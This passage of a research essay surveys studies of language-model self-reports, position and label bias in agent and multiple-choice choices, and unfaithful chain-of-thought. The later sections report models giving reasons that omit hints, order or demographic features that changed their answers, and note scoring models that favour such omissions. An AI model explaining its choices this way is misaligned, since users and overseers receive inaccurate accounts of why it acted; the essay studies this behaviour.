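The models chose when to use the tools, so they might have used `reset_state` when their ratings were at a peak and about to fall anyway. Szeider answers that the neutral tool had a smaller effect, even though the models also chose when to use it. This doesn't fully rule out the problem, because only the relief tool's description invited models to use it under strain. Whole sessions provide better evidence, because the timing of a single action doesn't matter. Between the early and late parts of a session, Grok's ratings rose by 1.26 points with the relief tool available and by 2.78 without it. The other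 models' ratings also rose less with it, though the difference was small for Gemini.

The last two columns of the table separate the effect of the tool's description from that of its message. With the relief description and a plainer message, the average fall was 1.29 points, at least as large as with the relief description and relief message together. Szeider therefore considers the description the main cause, although for Gemini the message worked equally well. The substitutes weren't entirely neutral, because the plainer message still told the model that its state had been reset, and the plainer description offered "a fresh start".

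To check whether the models were just going along with the description, Szeider told them to rate only progress on the task and to treat words like "strain" and "baseline" as cosmetic. Ratings still fell after tool use in two of the four models, by 2.41 points in Gemini (1.71 if every use counts equally) and 1.12 in Grok. It is unclear whether the instruction worked in the other two, because Opus stopped using the tool and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison.

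Nothing may have changed inside the models except what they were about to write, in which case they confabulated ratings that suited a story about relief. Alternatively, the description may have changed some internal state, and the ratings reflected that change. Szeider compares this second possibility to a patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain. We don't usually call that patient's report false, because the expectation of relief can change the pain itself.

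The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, since both predict the same fall. Either way, the ratings are useless as a measure of how the task is going. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that aren't acting as agents: anxiety-inducing prompts raise their scores on anxiety questionnaires, and relaxing prompts partly lower them again.

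### Measuring the state behind the words

Distinguishing a placebo effect from confabulation would require looking inside the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) offer a possible method in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that were also common in neutral text.

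The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In a message about taking Tylenol for pain, changing only the dose from a safe amount to a dangerous one made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers.

The vectors also affect what the model says it prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time over another would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful"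 added, or 15% with "hostile" added.

This is good evidence that something inside the model works a little like an emotion, in that it responds to situations and changes choices. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) similarly finds that candidate states for pleasantness in language models meet some minimal structural conditions, such as having a positive and a negative side and varying in strength. Neither result shows that a model describes these states correctly. Sonnet was choosing an activity rather than reporting on itself, and the "hostile" vector might have changed how it interpreted the activity.

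In principle, an experimenter could measure the activity of the "calm" and "desperate" vectors before and after a model uses the relief tool. If it didn't change, the placebo explanation would be much less plausible. But the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, so a description full of soothing words might activate "calm" by itself. It would be better to measure just before the model answers, where the vectors' activity had a correlation of 0.87 with their activity during the response, compared with 0.59 at the end of the user's message.

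### Reports that turn out to be accurate

Experimenters who train a preference into a model know what a correct self-description would be. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could report those weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training made them better at it.

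This is impressive because the weights were random, so nobody could have guessed them by judging which causes were plausible, as Nisbett and Wilson's observers did. The results come closer than any from concept injection to an accurate account of why a model chose as it did. But as Singh and colleagues note, the models may have been using stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as it happened, just as someone can report that they always buy the cheapest brand without having watched themselves choose.

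Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found that each model predicted itself better than a second model trained on the same behaviour did. A model might do this by working out how it would answer in the situation, which would give it an advantage over other models without requiring it to examine its own states. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues found that models predict similar models better, but have no extra advantage in predicting themselves.

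A useful check on a model's apparent success at reporting its own states is to compare it with an outsider without access to those states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that correctly inferred its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. Another model, given the same prompt and sentence, did just as well. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found that when models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations, simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels equally well.

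Sotala's essay *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* argues that some everyday reports are accurate in a more modest sense. In one example, Claude was co-writing a romance scene, stopped when it became more physical, and explained that it "got uncomfortable with the more detailed physical description". Something inside the model switched from going along to refusing, and discomfort plays much the same role in people. Sotala calls such states "functional feelings" and leaves open whether they involve any experience. On this view, saying it was "uncomfortable" may even be more honest than giving an ethical argument, if the model refused because of its training and came up with the argument afterwards.

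That seems reasonable as a description of what the model did. It is weaker as evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone reading the conversation could have said the same thing. Sotala recognises the related problem that developers could train a model to write "I don't feel comfortable" instead of "I can't help", changing only the wording.

Sotala finds stronger evidence in another of Lindsey's experiments. Opus 4.1 read a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall and had to give the first word that came to mind, but the software forced the answer "bread". When asked about the answer, the model normally said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the forced answer, the model sometimes said it had meant to say "bread". Injecting the concept after the answer had no similar effect, so the model's explanation seems to have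 depended on its earlier state rather than just the text.

The model then had to explain what bread had to do with a crooked painting. It made up a connection, though none had led to the answer, and the explanation was so strange that the model immediately retracted it.

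## How the order of a prompt changes the choice

A model can read its signal correctly and still choose an action because of where that action appears in a list. Sampling also changes choices, so the definition of an order effect has to compare probabilities. Let P(a | o) be the probability that the model picks action a when the prompt has order o. An order effect exists if P(a | o) differs between two orders of the same content.

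### Four influences on one menu

Suppose an agent's prompt lists four actions, followed by the agent's latest journal entries:

- A. `journal`: write a private entry
- B. `reach_out`: message the user, but only if something feels worth sharing
- C. `continue`: add to a conversation
- D. `silent`: do nothing

The agent picks `journal` 80% of the time. Position bias could explain this, because `journal` comes first, and so could label bias, because it is labeled A. The condition on `reach_out` also makes journaling the default, since the model can write an entry without first deciding that anything is worth sharing. The journal entries are the last thing the model reads before it answers, which may make another entry more likely. EMBER's menu had at least two of these features, since it listed journaling first and put a condition on contact.

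Reversing the list wouldn't tell these influences apart. `journal` would move to last place, but it would also become option D and end up right next to the journal entries. Each influence needs its own change, with everything else held fixed:

| Change to the prompt | Influence it isolates |
|---|---|
| Keep the order but reassign the letters, so `journal` is first and has the letter D | Label bias |
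| Reorder the actions, with each keeping its own label | Position bias |
| Remove the condition from `reach_out`, or add it to every action | The worded default |
| Replace the journal entries with equally long text on another subject | What the model read last |

A list labeled D, B, A, C looks odd, and that alone might affect the model's choice, so arbitrary codes such as K7 are safer labels than letters. The action's name is also a label, and to test whether it affects the choice, an experimenter would have to replace the word `journal` with a code and keep the description.

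The choice of new orders also matters. Rotating the list puts each action in each slot once, but `reach_out` still comes directly after `journal` in three of the four rotations. These four orders avoid that problem:

1. `journal`, `reach_out`, `silent`, `continue`
2. `reach_out`, `continue`, `journal`, `silent`
3. `continue`, `silent`, `reach_out`, `journal`
4. `silent`, `journal`, `continue`, `reach_out`

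Every action appears once in each slot and comes directly after every other action exactly once.

Published tests often don't separate an option's position from its letter. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) moved the correct answers to 899 teacher-exam questions through positions A to D. Some models avoided D, but D was always the last option, and the team acknowledge that their design can't show whether the letter or the position was responsible.

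Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, did vary labels and order separately, using an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. The model answered 67.6% of exam questions correctly with letter labels and a fixed order, 67.1% without the labels, and 64.6% with labels and a shuffled order. With no labels and a shuffled order, accuracy fell to 23.8%, about the level of guessing among four options. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the model had relied on shortcuts. A scoring fault seems at least as likely, because a model that loses three points or less from either change alone shouldn't drop to guessing level from both. In a more convincing test, the researchers put the correct answers only in slots that the model rarely chose, and accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

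### Choices that an agent acts on

Exam questions have right answers, whereas an agent often has to choose between several tools that would do the job equally well. *BiasBusters* (2025) defines tool-selection bias as a systematic preference for some tools for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. It compares the model's choices with an even split, using the total variation distance:

δ = ½ Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|

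Here K is the number of tools and pᵢ is the share of choices that go to tool i. The result is the fraction of choices that would have to move to make the shares equal. This fraction measures position bias when calculated by slot. When calculated by tool and averaged over all orders of the list, it measures a preference for particular tools, which shuffling the list can't remove. An even split is the right standard only for interchangeable options. Writing a journal entry and messaging a user are not interchangeable, so an agent that journals 80% of the time isn't necessarily biased.

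Order also affects simulated purchases. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues shuffled the products on a mock shopping page. The models favoured the top row but differed in which columns they favoured. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues had agents for businesses send offers to agents for customers. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a business much more than making a good offer. This differs from position bias in a list, because an agent that accepts the first offer may never compare it with the others.

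Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, measured how much such a preference harms the user. Models had to pick one of three or four generated images to return for each of 300 prompts about everyday scenes in ten countries. Seo showed each set in three orders and compared the model's choice with human ratings that the model never saw. The models ran without random sampling, so any change in the choice came from the order.

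Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, picked the first image 48.8% of the time, while an even split would have been 27.8%. Reordering the images changed its choice on 59.7% of the prompts. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, it picked the first image in each of three orders, and that was a different image each time. People had given those three images average ratings of 0, 0.5 and 0.83 out of 1.

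The model still picked the first image 51.8% of the time when Seo replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to the order, so the letters weren't responsible. For the sets of four, Seo added a fourth order so that every image appeared once in every slot. The slots then received 52.5%, 20.4%, 14.4% and 12.8% of the choices, which gives a δ of about 0.27. The model also responded to the images. It chose the output of the image generator with the highest human ratings 57.9% of the time, about twice the rate expected from an even split.

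### Keeping only the choices that agree

A model that only follows position will pick a different image each time the images rotate. Seo therefore kept only the prompts on which the model chose the same image in all three orders. The table shows how much higher the chosen image's rating was than the average for its set, which is the expected rating of a random pick.

| | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
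| All prompts | 0.039 | 0.097 |
| Same choice in all three orders | 0.141 | about 0.12 |
| Choice changed with the order | −0.030 | 0.068 |

(The 0.12 follows from the other figures and the share of prompts in each group.)

For the 4B model, agreement separated good choices from bad ones, but only 40.3% of the prompts passed. On the rest, the model did slightly worse than a random pick. Seo checked whether the filter had simply kept the easy prompts, and found that image ratings varied more within the sets it kept, which left more room for error. A wider spread could also make the best image easier to spot, so this doesn't fully rule out that the filter favored easy prompts. But the average gap between the best and worst images was 0.454 in the sets that passed and 0.404 in the others, a difference too small to explain much of the improvement.

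The filter was much less useful for Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger model from the same family. That model's choices were better than random even when they changed with the prompt order, so the filter mostly discarded good decisions.

Two models that both favour early slots will often agree for that reason alone, so their agreement cannot replace checking whether a model makes the same choice when the prompt is reordered. Seo also tested a weaker model that put 93.3% of its choices in the first two slots. On the 59 prompts where it agreed with the 4B model, the 4B model's choices were 0.060 worse than random.

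The 8B result also shows that a model can have a large order effect with almost no position bias. It picked the first image 27.3% of the time, close to an even split, yet reordering changed its choice on 43.0% of the prompts. It presumably favoured earlier images on some prompts and later ones on others, and these preferences cancelled out in the total. A test that only counts how often the model picks each position would have missed this order effect.

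### From five options to 160

An agent with many tools chooses among far more options than a model shown four images. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, tested mostly small and medium-sized open models on questions with one correct answer among 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 options. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly chose options near the start. This shift towards early options also happened when the team numbered the options in reverse, so it wasn't just a preference for low numbers.

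A longer list of options also makes the prompt longer, and the length alone might confuse a model. To test this, the team kept the options the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. The extra text raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about one point on average on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, but lowered it by 6.5 points on questions based on medical records. Length therefore matters somewhat, but it didn't cause the steady decline that adding options did.

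Lin and colleagues also found that as they added options, the probability the model gave to the correct answer fell sharply, while the score of the strongest wrong answer stayed fairly stable.

In another experiment, they left the correct answer out of a list of 80 options and noted which wrong answer the model chose. They then inserted the correct answer at various points in the list. The later it appeared, the more often the model kept its original choice. The model had processed the whole list before writing anything, so it can't have stopped early in the sense that a shopper might after finding something good enough.

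### Tests in which order mattered little

Several recent experiments found hardly any position bias. Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, showed models 200 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and asked which reply had succeeded. The order within each pair was random. Twelve of the 15 models picked the first reply between 45% and 58% of the time. With 200 pairs, an unbiased model would usually fall between 43% and 57%, so most of these results are consistent with no bias. The other three models picked the second reply 60% to 65.5% of the time.

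The models rated each reply from 1 to 4, with no ties, instead of naming a winner. The team hoped this format would limit position bias, and it may have. The same models also answered questions about the original poster's beliefs, emotions and intentions by picking one of four letters. Most spread their answers fairly evenly, but Gemma 4B, which had been near balance when rating replies, picked A for 52.5% of the questions about beliefs. So a balanced result on one task doesn't rule out position bias on another. Because the two tasks differ in several ways, the comparison doesn't show that ratings prevent the bias.

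Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about matters such as family and work. Each dilemma came with ten answers, each reflecting the values of a different cultural region. The order of the answers was balanced, and position had a "negligible" effect on the choice. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for the most uneven one, ranged from 0.05 to 0.09, below the usual threshold of 0.10.

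That threshold is rather generous with ten options. If models choose the first slot with a frequency p above 10%, and the other nine equally often, V is (p − 0.1)/0.9. V reaches 0.10 only when p reaches 19%, nearly twice the 10% expected by chance. The actual effect was smaller than that but easy to see. For nine of the ten regions, the models chose the first slot more often than expected. Of the times they chose the Eastern European answer, it was in first place 15.5% of the time and in eighth place 6.4%. The figures pool 17 models, so opposite preferences in different models could cancel out.

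The longest list that produced little order bias had 48 song titles, in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). Hashemi, Ji and colleagues gave 13 models the titles in random order and asked each model to choose four whose lyrics it wanted to read. Each model did this 1,440 times, each time with a different invented listener's age, country and musical tastes. An unbiased model would choose from each position about 120 times. Most models came close to this, but Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred early positions.

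People in Music Lab, a similar experiment from 2006, favoured early positions far more than the models did. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people don't have the patience to consider 48 songs. The two experiments weren't matched, because the people listened to different songs on a website and could sample as many as they liked, while the models had to choose exactly four titles. Still, a human in the agent's place wouldn't necessarily be less sensitive to order.

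Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in EMBER, was included in both the persuasion test and the song experiment, and it wasn't among the exceptions in either. This makes a strong general preference for the first slot a less likely explanation for its 22 journal entries. But neither test offered a menu of actions or made one action conditional, so the default in the prompt's wording remains a plausible explanation.

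### The same model in different tasks

Claude Haiku 4.5 also took part in both experiments and wasn't among the exceptions, but it had a very strong preference in a third. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices with no right answer, between two baby names, two numbers or two invented city names. They formed 200 pairs of each kind, showed each pair in both orders, and asked the question in 50 ways, for 20,000 comparisons per model and kind.

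| Share of choices for the first item | Names | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 51% | 48% |

A model that always prefers Emma to Olivia picks the first name in one order and the second in the other, so a consistent preference puts the share of first-name choices at exactly 50%. Any excess over 50% comes from comparisons where the model picked the first name in both orders. If f is the share of choices for the first name, the share of comparisons where the model picked the first name both times exceeds the share where it picked the second both times by 2f − 1. For Haiku 4.5 this difference is 64 percentage points, so the model changed its answer after the swap in at least 64% of comparisons of the same two names.

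The direction of the bias can also change with the subject. GPT-5 Mini picked the first and second baby names almost equally often but picked the second of two city names 61% of the time, even though the slots were the same in both tests.

### What predicts a large effect

A simple formula shows why close options should be the most vulnerable. Suppose the model gives option i a score uᵢ for its content and a bonus b for its slot, and chooses with probability

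P(i) ∝ exp(uᵢ + b)

If the first of two options gets a bonus of 1 added to its score, equally good options each win 73% of the time from the first slot and 27% from the second, so swapping them changes the probability by 46 percentage points. With the same bonus, an option whose content score is 3 higher than the other's wins 98% of the time from the first slot and 88% from the second, a difference of only 10 percentage points.

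The cultural dilemmas fit this pattern. Position mattered least for the Nordic answer, which models chose most often, and most for the Eastern European answer, which they chose least often. In Seo's experiment, however, closeness made only a modest difference. The 4B model changed its choice on 62.8% of the prompts whose images had the most similar ratings and on 53.6% of those whose ratings differed most. One reason may be that Seo measured closeness with human ratings. The formula depends on how close the options are for the model, and a weak model may not detect a difference that is obvious to people. Close options also aren't enough to produce a bias, because closeness has no effect if b is zero. Three of the five models, for example, showed almost no preference for either slot when choosing between baby names.

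Long lists are a good predictor of order bias in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but most models coped well with 48 song titles. Lin and colleagues' task had one correct answer, whereas the song models could pick any four titles and had a listener's tastes to guide them. Order bias is therefore a reasonable worry for an agent that has to find the one suitable tool among a hundred, but other long lists may not produce the same bias.

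Weaker models generally show more position bias. Seo found that the bias nearly vanished between the 4B and 8B models, and ruled out the larger model's compression as the cause by compressing the smaller one in the same way. The models that favoured early songs were also small. Haiku 4.5 is an exception. It scores well above GPT-4o on the general capability index that Hashemi and colleagues used, but it had by far the strongest preference for the first baby name. Capability seems to reduce position bias on average, but to be a weak predictor of how biased a particular model will be on a particular task.

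The wording of the question also matters. Blumer and colleagues found that commands tended to produce a stronger preference for the first item than other sentences did, and that a question containing a parenthesis could push the model towards the second. Some of these effects make sense. For example, when asked which of two names it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly gave the alphabetically first one. Others are harder to explain, such as the unusual results for "Please identify your preferred option among these two names". A developer could therefore change how often an agent acts by rephrasing the instruction above the menu.

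### Why position matters inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The models that write text use causal attention, which limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. The model therefore treats the options on a menu unequally even before it starts its answer, because it processes the fourth option using information from the first three but processes the first without information from the others.

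This asymmetry can build up over layers. For example, if each of four tokens gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token, the last token draws equally on all four in the first layer. It does so again in the second layer, but by then half of what it gets from the second token came from the first, and two-thirds of what it gets from the third came from the first two. The table shows how much of the last token's information comes from each position.

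| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Real transformers learn unequal weights, and each token also carries its own information forward directly, so the effect is much weaker than this. Many common methods for representing token position also counteract it by making attention fade with distance, which favours recent text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed how the two effects combine. Causal attention favours early tokens more strongly in deeper layers, while the fading favours nearby ones, and the balance depends on the model. This can explain why some models prefer the first option and others the last, but the theory alone doesn't predict which one a given model will prefer.

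The theory concerns where a model gets its information, but a model doesn't necessarily choose the option it draws on most. Lin and colleagues compared attention and choice directly with 80 options. Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list, and Phi-4-mini paid more attention to the later options, yet both mostly chose early ones. Given this result, the slight resemblance between the second row of the table and the slot shares of Seo's 4B model is probably a coincidence. Causal attention treats options unequally, but nobody has traced a path from this to a particular biased choice in these experiments.

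Labels can bias a choice through a simpler mechanism. A model that answers with a letter gives some letters a higher probability than others, whatever the question. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) attributed much of the bias in earlier models to this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. A letter's starting probability works like the prior on a story. If A starts at 40% and B, C and D at 20% each, another option must fit the question more than twice as well as A to be chosen. Label bias can't explain Seo's result, where the preference for the first image persisted after the change to arbitrary codes. It may still matter for an agent whose actions have ordinary names, since `journal` and `silent` are unlikely to be equally probable words.

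The third possible cause is the training text. People often put the most important item at the top of a list, and rankings and search results do so by design. A model that learns to predict such text should learn that writers tend to pick or discuss the first item. This explanation is plausible, and it would explain why wording matters, because different questions resemble different kinds of text. But none of these experiments tested it by changing the training data.

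### When the order is information

A model that favours the first option may be making a sensible inference if people tend to list their recommendation first. Suppose half of all prompt writers put the best of four options first and the other half list them at random. The first option is then the best one 62.5% of the time (50% plus a quarter of the other 50%), so a model without other information would be right most often by always choosing it. The experimenters shuffled their lists, but unless they stated this in the prompt, the model had no evidence that the order was meaningless.

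Hashemi and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this view. In one version, the prompt listed songs in random order, with the number of earlier agents who had recommended each. In another, the songs were sorted by that number, with the order explained. Sorting added no facts, because both versions included the numbers. Yet in 12 of the 13 models, it moved the recommendations further from those of agents given no numbers. Position had not affected most of the same models' choices when the order was random and unexplained, so they may have been responding to what the order meant. Or sorting may just have made the popular songs easier to find. Each agent's recommendations also changed the list for the next, which would have magnified even a small effect.

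The argument explains other results less well. GPT-5 Mini favoured the second city name and three models favoured the second Reddit reply, although no common convention puts the best option second. Order should also matter less when the model has good evidence about the options. Seo's 4B model was given the images and instructions on how to judge them, but it still returned an image rated 0 when one rated 0.83 was available. The 8B model was given the same uninformative order and did much better.

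Telling the model that the order is random would be a fairly direct test. The preference should disappear if it is based on inference and remain if it is built into the model's processing. Hashemi and colleagues propose a similar test, in which the most popular songs come last. A model that simply tends to choose early positions would pick the least popular songs, while one that chooses by popularity would pick from the bottom of the list.

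For an agent like EMBER, treating the order as information doesn't support the claim that the neurons determined the choice. The model may have inferred from the menu, perhaps correctly, that Savage expected it to journal most of the time. In that case, its choice would have been guided by what Savage wrote in the prompt rather than by the neurons.

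## Explanations that leave the order out

In its first message, EMBER said it was getting in touch because it had been thinking about associative memory. If the menu helped determine that choice, EMBER's explanation omits it. Savage didn't test this, but other researchers have repeatedly shown that a model's choice can depend on something it leaves out of its explanation.

### When the answer is always (A)

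In the classic experiment, reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models several solved multiple-choice questions, followed by a new one. In the biased version, they reordered the options in the solved questions so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on the new question, even when it was wrong. Their step-by-step reasoning included reasons for the answer on its merits but didn't mention the pattern.

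A similar test had little effect on newer models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, each preceded by three solved examples with the answer at B. When the right answer was elsewhere, the models picked B only 1–2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned position, but position had hardly influenced their answers. A longer run of examples might have had more effect.

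### Questions asked in both directions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unmentioned influences on models' answers without adding any to the prompts. They asked models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" In each pair, the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

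In one example, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared hemispheres and correctly said no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and said no again. Over 200 runs of each question, it said no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

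For the main results, the team asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if both accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the model's errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
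| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rates are hard to interpret because the team estimate that about 2% of their questions are still ambiguous. Swapping the names also changes what the question means, so this isn't a pure order effect, and a lean towards "no" is closer to label bias.

Another explanation is that different wordings lead a model to recall different facts, and the model reasons honestly from them. In the typical model, 52% of unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts without a change of argument, so this could explain many of them. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the models got the facts right for one version and wrong for the other, which suggests that they chose facts to suit the answer. But the rule for selecting pairs almost guarantees this pattern, because a pair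 counts only if the model does much worse on one version. The 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed are better evidence against this explanation.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Reasoning models write out long reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention in their thinking the hints that changed their answers, such as a professor's supposed opinion. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

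These rates are low, but models without this training do worse. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added the line "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to exam questions, varying the letter. When this changed the answer, R1 described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. They also used a black square to mark the right answer in a series of examples, then put the square next to an option that might be wrong. Three reasoning models acknowledged following the square 17–35% of the time, and the best non-reasoning model did so 3% of the time.

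Training may be part of the reason. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it gave higher scores to the ones that didn't mention the cue. A model trained to get high scores of this kind would learn to leave cues out, although GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the scoring models developers actually used.

Young extended Anthropic's test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among hint types, those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer had the lowest rate, at 35.5% across models.

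A model can acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but omit it from its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched both the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working and answer | 32.4% |
| Working only | 55.4% |
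| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best overall rate in the other study, but 92.5% of its cases were in the "working only" group. Some matches may be accidental, since the search terms included ordinary words such as "pattern" and "source". Still, newer reasoning models seem much more open than older ones only to someone who reads their working, and a user who receives a message from an agent usually sees just the final text.

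### Finding biases that nobody planted

Planted hints can only reveal influences that a researcher has already thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences. One language model reads a sample of inputs, such as loan applications, and suggests features that might affect decisions. It then writes two versions of an application for each feature, one with more of it and one with less. A feature counts as an unmentioned bias if it shifts the tested model's decisions by a statistically significant amount and the explanations cite it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

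In one case, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. The model called the applicant's debt insurmountable in one version but decided that good credit outweighed the same debt in the other. Overall, Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

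The search covered seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. It found known gender and race biases as well as new ones, such as a preference for formal writing. To test the method, the team gave a model 40 secret biases through its system prompt, and the search found 85% of them. Reasoning training made little difference in the one comparison they ran, where QwQ-32B and a non-reasoning relative had the same number of unmentioned biases on loans.

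An explanation that mentions a factor can also be inaccurate. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, sometimes just to say they were irrelevant, and the software counted those cases as mentions too.

### One feature, two opposite reasons

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of order changing both a model's choice and the reason it gives. The researchers took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one serious flaw. Each model was shown 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to pick the sounder version each time.

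Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound version over the flawed one about 66% of the time, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs a model gets right in both orders plus half the share it gets right in only one. Opus 4.6 therefore got about 2 × (66 − 43) = 46% of pairs right in one order and wrong in the other. The same calculation gives roughly 15–20% for the best models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5.

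Sampling probably accounts for some of these changes, since each model usually judged each order once. But sampling alone would produce as many errors in one order as in the other, and the models were right more often when the sound version came first. The rates also overstate how often such changes would occur with ordinary material, because the team had removed pairs that several models found easy.

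In one pair, the flawed version excluded certain failures when calculating a win rate. When the model saw the sound version first, it wrote that the exclusion "raises a red flag". When the flawed version came first, the model praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect under study. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, and only comparing them shows that the model's view of the exclusion depended on the order.

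### What follows from a changed choice

The argument that such an explanation is incomplete has three premises:

1. The model's choice changes with the order, by more than sampling would explain.
2. The content of the options is the same in both orders.
3. The stated reason cites only content.

The cited content was present both when the model chose the option and when it didn't, so it can't be the whole cause of the choice. It may still have contributed, and this doesn't show that the model knew about the order's influence and hid it.

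An explanation that doesn't mention order leaves out more when order has a larger effect. In the earlier example of two equally good options, each won 73% of the time from the first slot and 27% from the second, so at least 63% (46/73) of its wins from the first slot would have been losses from the second. The much better option won 98% of the time from the first slot and 88% from the second, so the minimum is only about 10%.

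An incomplete reason may still be partly true. Lanham and colleagues (2023) make a related point in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, that even reasoning written after the model has settled on a conclusion can be faithful. Ebadian and colleagues provide some evidence that incomplete reasons can be partly true. They took the pairs that a model got right in only one order and had another model check the reason it gave for the right choice. Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92.0% of these cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%. But the flaw was equally visible in the other order, where the model chose the flawed version anyway, so even a reason that correctly identified the flaw did not fully explain the choice.

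When two options are equally good, a model can accurately report that they are about equal and that its choice is arbitrary. If it instead describes one as better, it has invented a difference. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were in much the same position as a model choosing between two similar names, because they had no real difference in quality to report. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning is more likely when a model has only a weak belief about the answer.

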